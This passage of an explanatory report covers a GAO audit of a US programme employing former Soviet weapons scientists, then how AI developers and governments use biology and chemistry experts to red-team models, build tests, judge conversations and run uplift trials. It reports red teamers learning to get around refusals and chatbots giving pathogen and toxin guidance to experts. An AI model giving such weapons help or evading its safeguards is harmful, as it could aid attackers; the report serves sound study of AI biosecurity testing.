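A full comparison would also have to include any harm the programmes may have done. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, argued in an Associated Press report carried by the Lincoln Daily News (2011) that the Moscow centre's support for weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good the centre did. Another person quoted in the report replied that Russia's military institutes were a much smaller threat to the United States than the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told GAO that the Energy Department's money helped them recruit and keep younger staff, which gives Sokolski's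 objection some support. Many institute officials worried about losing people to America and Western Europe. They valued the programme for keeping laboratories staffed, which is a different aim from keeping expertise away from Iran.

### What the programmes counted instead

The Energy Department said that by April 2007 IPP had supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and created 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs. GAO checked both claims that year. It selected 207 of the programme's 929 projects and found complete payment records for 97 of those 207, covering 6,453 people.

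Of those people, 3,472, or 54%, claimed no weapons experience. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to participants. In 58 of the 97 projects, too few participants had relevant experience to meet the department's 60% minimum. On a $1 million project to build a particle accelerator, 66 of the 75 paid participants claimed no weapons background. Another project listed 27 people in its proposal and eventually paid 152.

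GAO also found that 972 of the participants, or 15%, were born in 1970 or later. They were at most about 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed, so they are unlikely to have worked on its weapons.

GAO did not choose the projects at random, so the 54% may not hold for the whole programme. The scientists' declarations could also overstate or understate their weapons experience. When a Defense Department audit found that 90% of the participants on one biological detection project lacked weapons experience, officials at the American laboratory in charge insisted that the Russians had been told not to discuss such experience. GAO replied that the project's leader and other scientists had been free to declare their backgrounds to the organisation that paid them.

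Whether to include younger scientists is harder to decide than the audit suggests. Officials at Livermore argued for including them because older colleagues can pass on weapons expertise. Ball found that older scientists were less likely to consider working in the four countries, and *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper from the same survey, reports that younger scientists were more likely to put individual interests before social responsibility. Younger participants may therefore have been more willing to leave but had less expertise to sell. The department had no clear policy on whether willingness to leave or expertise mattered more.

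The job figures were worse. An official at one large American company had estimated its total by dividing what the company spent at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of a Russian engineer in its Moscow office. GAO could not confirm many of the jobs when it asked the institutes:

| Project | Jobs claimed | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Radioisotope production | 350 | At most 160 people at the institute, most of them part-time |
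| Thorium reactor fuel | 510 | Over 400 of the jobs depended on a separate Energy Department contract; at most 12 people still worked on it |
| Two projects by one US company | 250 | At the institute GAO visited, production had not started and no scientist had moved into it |

Of the 2,790 jobs, 898 were part-time. The department did not require people who took these jobs to leave their institutes, so some may have split their time between making a product and working on weapons technology.

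Even an accurate headcount would not have measured the reduction in risk. For each person, that reduction is roughly (p₀ − p₁) × h, where p₀ is the chance that they would spread dangerous expertise without the programme, p₁ is the chance with it, and h is the harm this would do. Counting people is a good measure only if this product is the same for everyone. For example, a programme that pays 1,000 people and lowers each one's chance of leaking expertise from 0.02% to 0.01% prevents 0.1 leaks on average. One that pays 20 people and lowers each one's chance from 5% to 3% prevents 0.4. If the leaks are equally harmful, the second programme reduces risk four times as much with one-fiftieth of the headcount.

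It was never clear how many people had a high value of h. Schweitzer recalls that in the early 1990s the common estimate in Washington was about 500, counting only scientists able to lead a weapons programme. He put the number at about 60,000, because most countries of concern already had leaders and needed specialists and engineers to solve particular problems. If the 500 figure was right, the Energy Department could have paid 16,770 people and missed nearly all of the scientists who could lead a programme.

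The department based its targets on a similar estimate of 60,000 from 1991. It aimed to engage 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015 and kept that target even after acknowledging in 2006 that the number at risk had fallen to about 35,000.

### The Energy Department's reply

The department accepted eight of GAO's 11 recommendations but rejected the most important one, to reassess whether the programme was still needed, saying it had already done so. GAO replied that those reviews, from 2004 and 2006, covered the department's scientist programmes as a whole and predated the closure of the Nuclear Cities Initiative. Department officials also argued that Russia's recovery was uneven and that, although the threat of mass migration had passed, foreign governments might still recruit particular scientists. That is a reasonable argument for a smaller programme aimed at those scientists, but it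 makes a target of 17,000 people harder to defend.

After a congressional hearing, the department carried out an internal review. GAO reported that officials checked every payment since 1994, identified at least one institute of possible concern and cancelled two projects there. They also decided to phase out more than 50 projects at lower-priority institutes by 2010, and the department's intelligence office began checking lists of participants. In October 2008 the Secretary of Energy told Congress that continued engagement still served American interests.

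In its budget request for 2010, the department stopped using the number of scientists engaged and the number moved into private jobs as performance measures. It kept only the amount of money that came from sources other than the US government. That amount is easier to verify than a job in a Russian laboratory, but a project can attract plenty of private money without involving anyone dangerous. In 2011 the department told GAO it had commissioned a new assessment of the risk that expertise would spread, with input from intelligence and two outside panels. It also said it now regarded commercial success as a secondary benefit.

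### How job programmes came to count participants

In her Arms Control Association article, Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, attributes the drift from redirection to engagement mainly to how bureaucracies behave. Creating a civilian job for a weapons designer was hard, especially in a country with little experience of markets, and Congress was sometimes sceptical of the effort. The science centres and IPP could report that they had engaged tens of thousands of experts, but they never created more than a few thousand jobs. Neither programme kept accurate records of those jobs or checked how many still existed after several years.

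Each department also fell back on its usual way of working. The State Department, used to diplomacy, designed a selection process that kept the science centres' funders in agreement rather than one for seeking out the riskiest scientists or the most promising businesses. When the Moscow centre set up a new scheme to create jobs, over 90% of the money came from US government agencies, most of which wanted short research contracts. The Energy Department's national laboratories had enough power to steer IPP money towards their own preferences, and they ignored headquarters' requests for better records.

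The shortage of jobs strengthened Russian security officials' existing suspicion that the Americans had come to spy. Russia became less cooperative, which made American critics more suspicious of Russia.

One of Weiner's three proposed remedies is regular review by outside organisations with technical expertise, preferably nongovernmental ones. She thinks Congress lacks the expertise and the incentive to do this regularly, and that its members can use GAO's investigations for political ends. GAO investigated the Nuclear Cities Initiative twice in the programme's first few years, before its projects could reasonably have produced much. GAO also found that IPP had funded institutes working on Iran's Bushehr reactor, and critics used this to claim, wrongly in her view, that America was paying for an Iranian weapons programme. Nongovernmental reviewers can have political aims too, but Weiner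 says Congress could commission competing reviews or stop using partisan reviewers.

She also wants programmes to publish their measures and decision rules, as the US Army does with many of its field manuals. Outsiders could then have seen that IPP, which was supposed to create jobs, was mostly counting people. Publication would not have fixed a bad measure, though, and even an accurate count of lasting jobs would have needed a comparison group to show that the jobs kept weapons expertise from spreading.

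Finally, Weiner proposes giving programme managers more authority to share information and coordinate with other agencies. Some in Washington wanted a senior presidential appointee to take charge of all the work with Russia, but she thinks an appointee would have missed many everyday problems. For example, the Moscow and Kyiv centres had different rules on how many weapons experts a project needed.

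## How do AI developers and governments work with biology and chemistry experts?

AI developers use experts to describe how someone might misuse a model, write and grade test questions, attack the model, draft rules for its answers, check its safeguards and judge suspicious conversations. Some of these experts are employees, and others work for contractors, research groups or governments. Where they work affects what they can see and what they can say in public.

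### An early case

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, was one of the first experts to do this work. He chaired Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that wrote biology questions with OpenAI. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) says that Gryphon began working with AI developers in February 2023 and that Anthropic first approached it to red-team Anthropic's models.

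That year Casagrande carried a small box into the White House grounds to brief officials. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had given him the recipe. Dance's New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, which quotes Kevin Esvelt, reports instead that Esvelt questioned ChatGPT and packed the box, and that an unnamed colleague took it to the meeting. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same box.

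The box got officials' attention, but it was weak evidence of what a novice could do, because Esvelt is a genetic engineer and could tell whether the instructions were right. The ingredients were also unassembled, so the demonstration did not test the laboratory work.

Casagrande was more cautious in his written statement to a Senate forum in December 2023. He was dismayed by how much information the models contained, but said nobody had yet run an experiment large enough to measure how much they would help an attacker.

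In April 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte bought nearly all of Gryphon's assets. Deloitte (2024) said that Gryphon's team would join the firm, so a developer that names Deloitte as a tester of biological risks is probably working with some of Gryphon's former staff.

### What the experts do

The work starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they would need to know and where they would get stuck. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes building one with specialists who had decades of experience. They defined which information is dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to pose a danger. Developers need such specialists because an engineer can see that an answer sounds alarming but usually can't tell whether it would help an attacker past an obstacle or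 just repeats what attackers already know.

A threat model can be too narrow. Gryphon held workshops for Anthropic with more than 20 biosecurity experts, partly to get developers to consider other kinds of harm, such as damage to ecosystems. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that the field still concentrates on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects chemical weapons, explosives, terrorist groups and states. Making a chemical weapon involves different technical steps, so a test about viruses cannot replace one about chemicals. They add that companies lack the classified intelligence needed to understand real attackers, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. Hiring a chemist helps a company address chemical weapons but does not give it access to intelligence.

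Experts then turn the threat model into questions. For Anthropic, Gryphon wrote several dozen questions that covered the whole route to a biological weapon, and asked each one at least ten times because a model's answers vary. This work requires people who know where projects fail and can spot plausible mistakes in the answers. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well models recognise chemicals from images. Experts assembled a set of 105 chemicals for the test, and wrote correct answers to the safe questions and criteria for refusing the dangerous ones.

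Experts cannot grade every answer by hand. In another test, Gryphon put more than a dozen questions to current and simulated older models 10,000 times. If it asked each question 10,000 times, even 12 questions would produce 120,000 answers. An expert who spent two minutes on each would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Anthropic therefore wanted its experts' knowledge built into automated tests that it could repeat on later models. But an error in an expert's marking scheme then affects every model tested with it.

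Some experts also provide human scores for comparison. SecureBio, the research organisation that studied transcripts from the 2025 laboratory trial, tests models before release and compares their results with those of human specialists. A developer can then tell whether a score of 40%, for example, is typical of a beginner or a virologist.

In red teaming, a virologist who gets a vague answer can recognize what detail is missing and ask for it. Anthropic's biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours red teaming its model over six months in 2023, including time learning how to get around its refusals. They used a secure interface without the monitoring that protected the public product, so their findings described the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

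The next step is to decide what the model may say. OpenAI's default for the public is to explain dual-use subjects at a high level and withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. Engineers can train a model to follow that rule, but they need a biologist to judge when explaining a technique becomes help with carrying it out. Some cases remain disputed. Amazon's set of chemicals, for example, had a "contested" category alongside the dangerous and safe ones.

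Checking the safeguards is a separate job, because a model with dangerous knowledge may still be hard to misuse. Pairs of red teamers and biologists at OpenAI do the most sophisticated checks. OpenAI also runs bounty programmes, which reward outside researchers who find weaknesses. Its job advert, *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, says the person hired will lead the final review of biological risk before the company makes an award.

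The last step is judging real users' conversations. When OpenAI's monitors detect suspicious biological activity, they block the answer and start an automated review, and a human reviewer looks at the case when needed. The company can suspend the account and, in the worst cases, may tell the police. Most flagged conversations are probably harmless. Suppose ten in a million conversations are dangerous, and a filter catches all ten but also flags one in a thousand harmless ones. Reviewers would get about 1,010 conversations, about 1,000 of them harmless. A reviewer without scientific training would struggle to tell the ten dangerous ones from a doctoral student's questions about a thesis.

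### How instructions affect what red teamers find

Developers usually tell their red teamers what to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes giving outside experts instructions, an interface for testing and a format for recording their findings. These instructions can change the results even when the model stays the same.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and from defining harm in detail to not defining it at all.

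The researchers then took five sets of instructions that organisations, including Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, had given to human red teamers. They adapted each set to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same AI attacker generated 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried every attack on five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attempts.

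Instructions that named the harm either very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Short and long instructions were also more successful than medium-length ones. Examples of harm were associated with more successful attacks, and explicit definitions of harm with fewer. This is awkward for developers because definitions are one of the main things their experts supply.

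That does not mean developers should drop the definitions, because their effect is hard to separate from those of length and examples. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the other three features came with the five original texts. The attackers were also AI agents, and an experienced microbiologist may pay less attention to the wording of a task. It is safer to conclude that two developers could report different failure rates for the same model because they wrote different instructions. Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish the instructions with the results.

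SecureBio advised NIST, the US standards agency, to make red teaming structured enough to evaluate at scale while leaving testers room to be creative. A fixed list of dangers to test for makes models easier to compare, but testers may miss a danger that nobody thought to include.

### The hiring of 2026 and its critics

In March 2026 the BBC and other outlets reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising for chemical weapons experts. Konrad (2026) had already written about the adverts on 21 January, in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, and called them "potentially troubling".

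The job in Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) covers nearly every step described above. The manager would build threat models, design tests, review user traffic, help engineers improve detection systems and respond quickly to dangerous requests. Anthropic wanted experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and mentioned work at international inspectorates, national laboratories and defence contractors as useful background. This is further evidence that developers mostly want domain experts rather than people who have made weapons.

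Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) quotes an OpenAI advert for a research engineer who would be responsible for the scientific validity of its tests for dangerous capabilities, which cover CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The work includes building the test data and marking schemes and advising on thresholds. OpenAI separately advertised a red-teaming job that is closer to the work of what most people would call a weapons expert.

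| Job | Background sought | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic policy manager, chemical weapons and explosives | Doctorate in chemistry or a related field; 5–8 or more years in chemical weapons or explosives defence | $245,000–285,000 |
| OpenAI researcher, biological and chemical risks | Research engineering; "US person" status | Up to $455,000 |
| OpenAI biosafety red teaming specialist | At least 8 years of technical CBRN experience | $158,400–320,000, plus equity |

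Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse by July, including one for an analyst of radiological and nuclear harms, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). Axios gave a slightly lower pay range for the OpenAI researcher, $295,000 to $445,000.

Governments struggle to match these salaries. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute can earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), $50,000 less than the bottom of Anthropic's range. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, but that cuts early in the second Trump administration depleted this expertise. The White House is now trying to strengthen its defences against biological attack again.

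A BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline says some experts fear that hiring weapons specialists gives AI tools information about weapons, even if the developers tell the tools not to use it. Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher, asked whether it is ever safe to use AI systems to handle such information. She also objected that no treaty or other regulation covers this work and that it happens "out of sight".

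Anthropic told the BBC that the job was similar to others it had already created in sensitive areas. A spokesperson told Axios that the company hires people who understand these harms so they can stress-test its systems and strengthen its defences before it releases a model.

I think the firms have the stronger argument about the model itself. A model does not learn from an expert's questions or grades unless the developer later trains it on them. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported that the new manager would help train Claude, but teaching a model to refuse requires examples of dangerous requests, not correct answers to them. Gryphon also found useful weapons information in models in 2023, so excluding experts would not have kept that knowledge out.

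The threat models, questions and marked answers are a bigger worry, because they would be valuable to anyone who stole them. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that such material was likely to be sensitive, and said the work needed trusted partners and strong information security. It did not address Hare's complaint about the lack of outside oversight in either of its replies to the press.

### Contractors, laboratories and government testers

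An AI company that needs 30 biologists for two weeks will usually hire them through a contractor. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants and Deloitte graded their work. Amazon's technical report on its first Nova models (2025) covers red teaming by outsiders separately from the work of its own staff and automated systems. Amazon's outside testers have included Deloitte, the assessment firm Nemesys Insights and a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University.

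Nemesys's work for Amazon grew quickly. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study in which Nemesys chose 120 questions and had three experts blind-score each answer for accuracy, completeness and safety. The firm then ran a study with nearly 800 participants for Nova 2.0 Lite.

National laboratories can offer weapons expertise that a company could not easily hire. OpenAI has worked with Los Alamos to study how AI is used in laboratories, and Anthropic says that staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year red-teaming Claude. Google DeepMind works with Lawrence Livermore. AI News (2026) reports that DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have formed more than 15 partnerships on biological risks within a year, but they named only a few of the partners. At least some of the work with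 Livermore is about designing antibodies rather than preventing misuse, so the number of partnerships is a poor measure of how much expert scrutiny Gemini gets.

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-known government tester. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of about 100, including weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, backed by £360 million in government funding. The institute tells companies about the weaknesses it finds, and the companies try to fix them. It says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. However, it has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell it how they train their models.

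Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will get about $10 million this year. The British figure appears to cover several years, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Both bodies have worked with OpenAI. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that CAISI also test biological design tools, which are specialised models that help scientists design things such as proteins. Some come from groups that do not sell them and may have no safety staff or budget for outside testers, which makes government testing of their tools more useful.

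### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a second organisation, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says it will bring AI and biology specialists together to help the UK understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Its first tasks do not include testing developers' models; they are to detect new threats earlier and to speed up development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures.

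The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them. Most of the companies' share appears to be in kind:

- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support.

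Model credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab can't pay a virologist's salary with them. The £100 million of public money is therefore a better guide to how many experts the lab could hire. Google DeepMind will also contribute scientists and biosecurity experts to joint research, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide its biological AI models.

The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, whose members the government has not yet named. Taking credits from AI companies seems reasonable for an organisation that develops vaccines with their models. The credits would become a problem if ministers later asked the lab whether those models were safe, because the lab would be judging two of its main suppliers.

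### Vetting, secrecy and independence

Developers have good reasons to vet these experts, who will see dangerous answers and know where the safeguards are weak. OpenAI's researcher has to be a "US person" under export control rules, which means a citizen, a permanent resident, or someone with refugee or asylum status. That rules out most of the world's biologists and chemists, including many who know about weapons programmes in other countries. For its bounty programmes, OpenAI reviews applications and invites some experts it already knows, which helps keep dangerous people out but also lets the company choose who critiques it.

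There is also a good reason for confidentiality, because publishing the most dangerous answers could help someone cause harm. Casagrande said only what he could share publicly, and Anthropic withheld the details of its 2023 findings. But secrecy can cover much more than dangerous details. David Relman's agreement stops him from naming the product he tested, although its name would not help anyone build a weapon. Developers could safely publish who tested a model, for how long and under what instructions, and in most cases whether they acted on the testers' advice.

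Control over publication matters even when a company is fairly open. Amazon's staff wrote both reports on the Nova models and stated in each that outside reviewers agreed the models were safe to release. Nemesys's own, more guarded conclusion was that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. The two statements are compatible but leave quite different impressions. Amazon did publish that conclusion, and after Nemesys found that Nova 2.0 Lite gave meaningful uplift in planning radiological attacks, Amazon disclosed the finding and added safeguards.

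Krishna and colleagues also call Nemesys an independent auditor, but auditors normally check someone else's work, and Nemesys itself ran the human study that was a large part of the evidence. Amazon does not say what it paid Nemesys, but a firm that wants the next contract has some reason not to upset its client. The same incentive applies to Deloitte, and before it Gryphon, which between them have worked for Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Using the same specialists makes it easier to compare models, but if they overlook a danger, several developers may overlook it too.

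The UK institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need to please a paying client. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded the institute and now chairs it, also sold his shares in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. But the institute still relies on companies for early access to their models, and it shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. As a result, outsiders often can't tell whether its experts had concerns about a model or whether the company acted on them.

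## What have experts and controlled trials found when testing AI models?

Published evidence on whether AI models could help people make weapons comes from three kinds of test. In the first, experts read a model's answers and judge how dangerous they are. In the second, researchers give a model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and compare its score with experts' scores. In the third, an uplift trial, they compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

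Models' answers have alarmed some experts, and models now outscore virologists on a difficult benchmark, but a laboratory trial with 153 beginners found no clear benefit from AI. These results are compatible, because a model can answer questions better than a virologist and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

### Experts' judgements of the answers

In April 2026 The New York Times reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with it. In the same article, David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who tested an unnamed chatbot before its release, said it had explained how to alter a notorious pathogen to resist treatment, then planned how to release the pathogen in a public place. He said the chatbot answered questions that he "hadn't thought to ask".

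An anonymous scientist in the Midwest asked Google's Deep Research tool how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and got 8,000 words of instructions. He said they were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. Kevin Esvelt of MIT shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one, Claude proposed a new toxin for use on animals, which Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt to people fairly easily.

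The newspaper showed the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because their main problem may be turning a virus into a weapon rather than making it.

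OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Only Google said that the information was public. OpenAI said one of Esvelt's examples did not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to do harm, and Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. (The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI disputes.)

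Neither Google's reply nor the experts' alarm settles how much the models help. Public information can still take a beginner weeks to find, check and organize, and a transcript can't show how far the same person would have got with a search engine.

Like Esvelt's White House demonstration, the transcripts also have the weakness that an expert asked the questions. Scientists naturally share the conversations that worry them. If someone shares the worst three of 200 conversations, readers learn that the model can give such answers but not how often it does. Expert judgement is good at finding dangers that nobody thought to test for, as in Relman's case, but it doesn't measure them well.

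The same article reports that police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician in August 2025 and accused him of trying to extract a toxin for an Islamic State plot. A lead investigator said the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. If the accusation is right, some would-be attackers do consult AI tools, but the case doesn't show that he got further with them than he would have with books. As a physician, he also wasn't a complete novice.

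### How models compare with virologists on a benchmark

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology experiments. Experts wrote the questions. Other experts reviewed them, according to *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench web page that tracks models' scores. Each question has four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16.

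The experts who took the test answered questions they had not seen before. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each one and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22.2%.

The experts' score looks low partly because misjudging one statement loses the whole question. If every question had seven statements, each judged independently, someone who judged 80% of statements correctly would get 21% of the questions right, and someone who judged 90% correctly would get 48%. A model could therefore double the experts' score by being about ten percentage points more accurate on each statement.

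The best model in SecureBio's original study outperformed 94% of the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), even within their own specialities. TakeOverBench lists VCT scores of 44% for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. SecureBio has since tested a pre-release model that beat every other model it had tried on the VCT. Scores on SecureBio's public dashboard were still rising, so the best current models probably score well above 48%.

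Scores from different developers' reports are harder to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined reports on three models from spring 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and o3. All three included a version of the VCT, but not all used the format described above, and one version had a single right answer per question. Guessing on such a test with four options would score 25%, more than the experts scored on the harder version. Only the Gemini 2.5 Pro report gave margins of error, and it was the only one without human scores.

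Refusals also distort the results. On two related SecureBio tests, about human pathogens and molecular biology, Claude Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. A model that refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the rest right will score 30% if refusals count as wrong. That score would be a poor guide to what the model knows, which matters if someone later finds a way past the refusals.

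A high benchmark score is better evidence of specialist knowledge than of the ability to do a specialist's job. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models did best on well-documented tasks that mostly involved writing code, where they beat the experts. They were closer to the experts' level on tasks that needed biological creativity. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio and its AI team, write in *2025 in Review* (2026) that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question".

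### Beginners working at a computer

A trial can test whether beginners can use the information a model provides. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports on 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, took written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with or without AI. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours.

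AI raised beginners' average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio, and the percentage of correct answers was about three and a half times as high. On the VCT, beginners scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. Beginners with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores, but not on molecular biology, where they scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

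The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had no AI and at most half an hour per question, while the beginners had ample time. Only ten people took the written tests, and some of the participants, though novices in biology, had experience writing prompts or evaluating models. The comparison between beginners with and without AI is fairer, and a gap as large as 27.7% to 5.1% is hard to explain by anything except the models.

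On one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology design problem, the group without AI did slightly better than the group with it (58.2% versus 53.4%). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem, and suspect this removed most of the advantage of using AI. If so, much of the models' value lies in finding the right material quickly. But the result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

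The beginners also failed to use much of the information the models could provide. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, almost twice the score of beginners who could consult it. Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without. A confident mistake matters more in a laboratory than on a written test because it can waste a week's work.

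The study's finding that safeguards were weak is based on the 89.6% of participants with AI who didn't mention difficulty getting past them. This figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests succeeded.

### Beginners working in a laboratory

Written answers don't test hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. Over three days, ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a medically useful protein. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, while the other five had only the internet.

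Three of the five participants with ChatGPT finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt the totals were four and three, and tests confirmed the protein in three cases with ChatGPT and two without. Seven finishers can't split evenly between two groups, so even if ChatGPT made no difference, the group using it would come out ahead half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The results are consistent with AI helping, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but also with it having no effect or getting in the way.

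Their observations of people working are more useful. An early version of the setup used a model that could process video and speak, and it kept giving volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Volunteers found the voice and video distracting and relied on the written instructions instead. The pilot itself used a text-only model, which avoided these problems, but some volunteers said that reading its long answers slowed them down.

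Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory near Boston. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that protect public versions, and gave the other 76 only the internet. All participants first had four hours of training in using AI.

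The participants worked on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three central tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the main question was how many participants would complete all three. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

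Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), and five without it did (6.6%).

| Trial and task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift*: VCT questions answered correctly | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues: experiment finished in two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Hong and colleagues: whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

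### What nine successes can rule out

AI made no statistically significant difference in this trial, but that doesn't rule out an effect, because only nine people finished. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have been ahead.

Hong and colleagues estimate that beginners with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI seriously hinders beginners or that it more than doubles their chances.

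The trial does rule out some predictions. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% and 27%. If 27% had been right, about 21 people with AI would have finished. Instead, 17 fewer did, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

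But in both predictions, AI also slightly more than doubled the success rate, an effect still within the confidence interval. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how hard the work was for beginners, though they may still be right about how much AI helps.

The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that very few people can do without AI, so that any help from AI shows up clearly. Hong and colleagues used such a task, but very few people could do it with AI either.

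The rest of the data suggests a modest benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. These results are not independent, because a group that is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

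The estimate of 1.4 is probably the best single number available for beginners in a laboratory. The researchers turned to this method because so few people had finished, so the estimate is less reliable than the main result.

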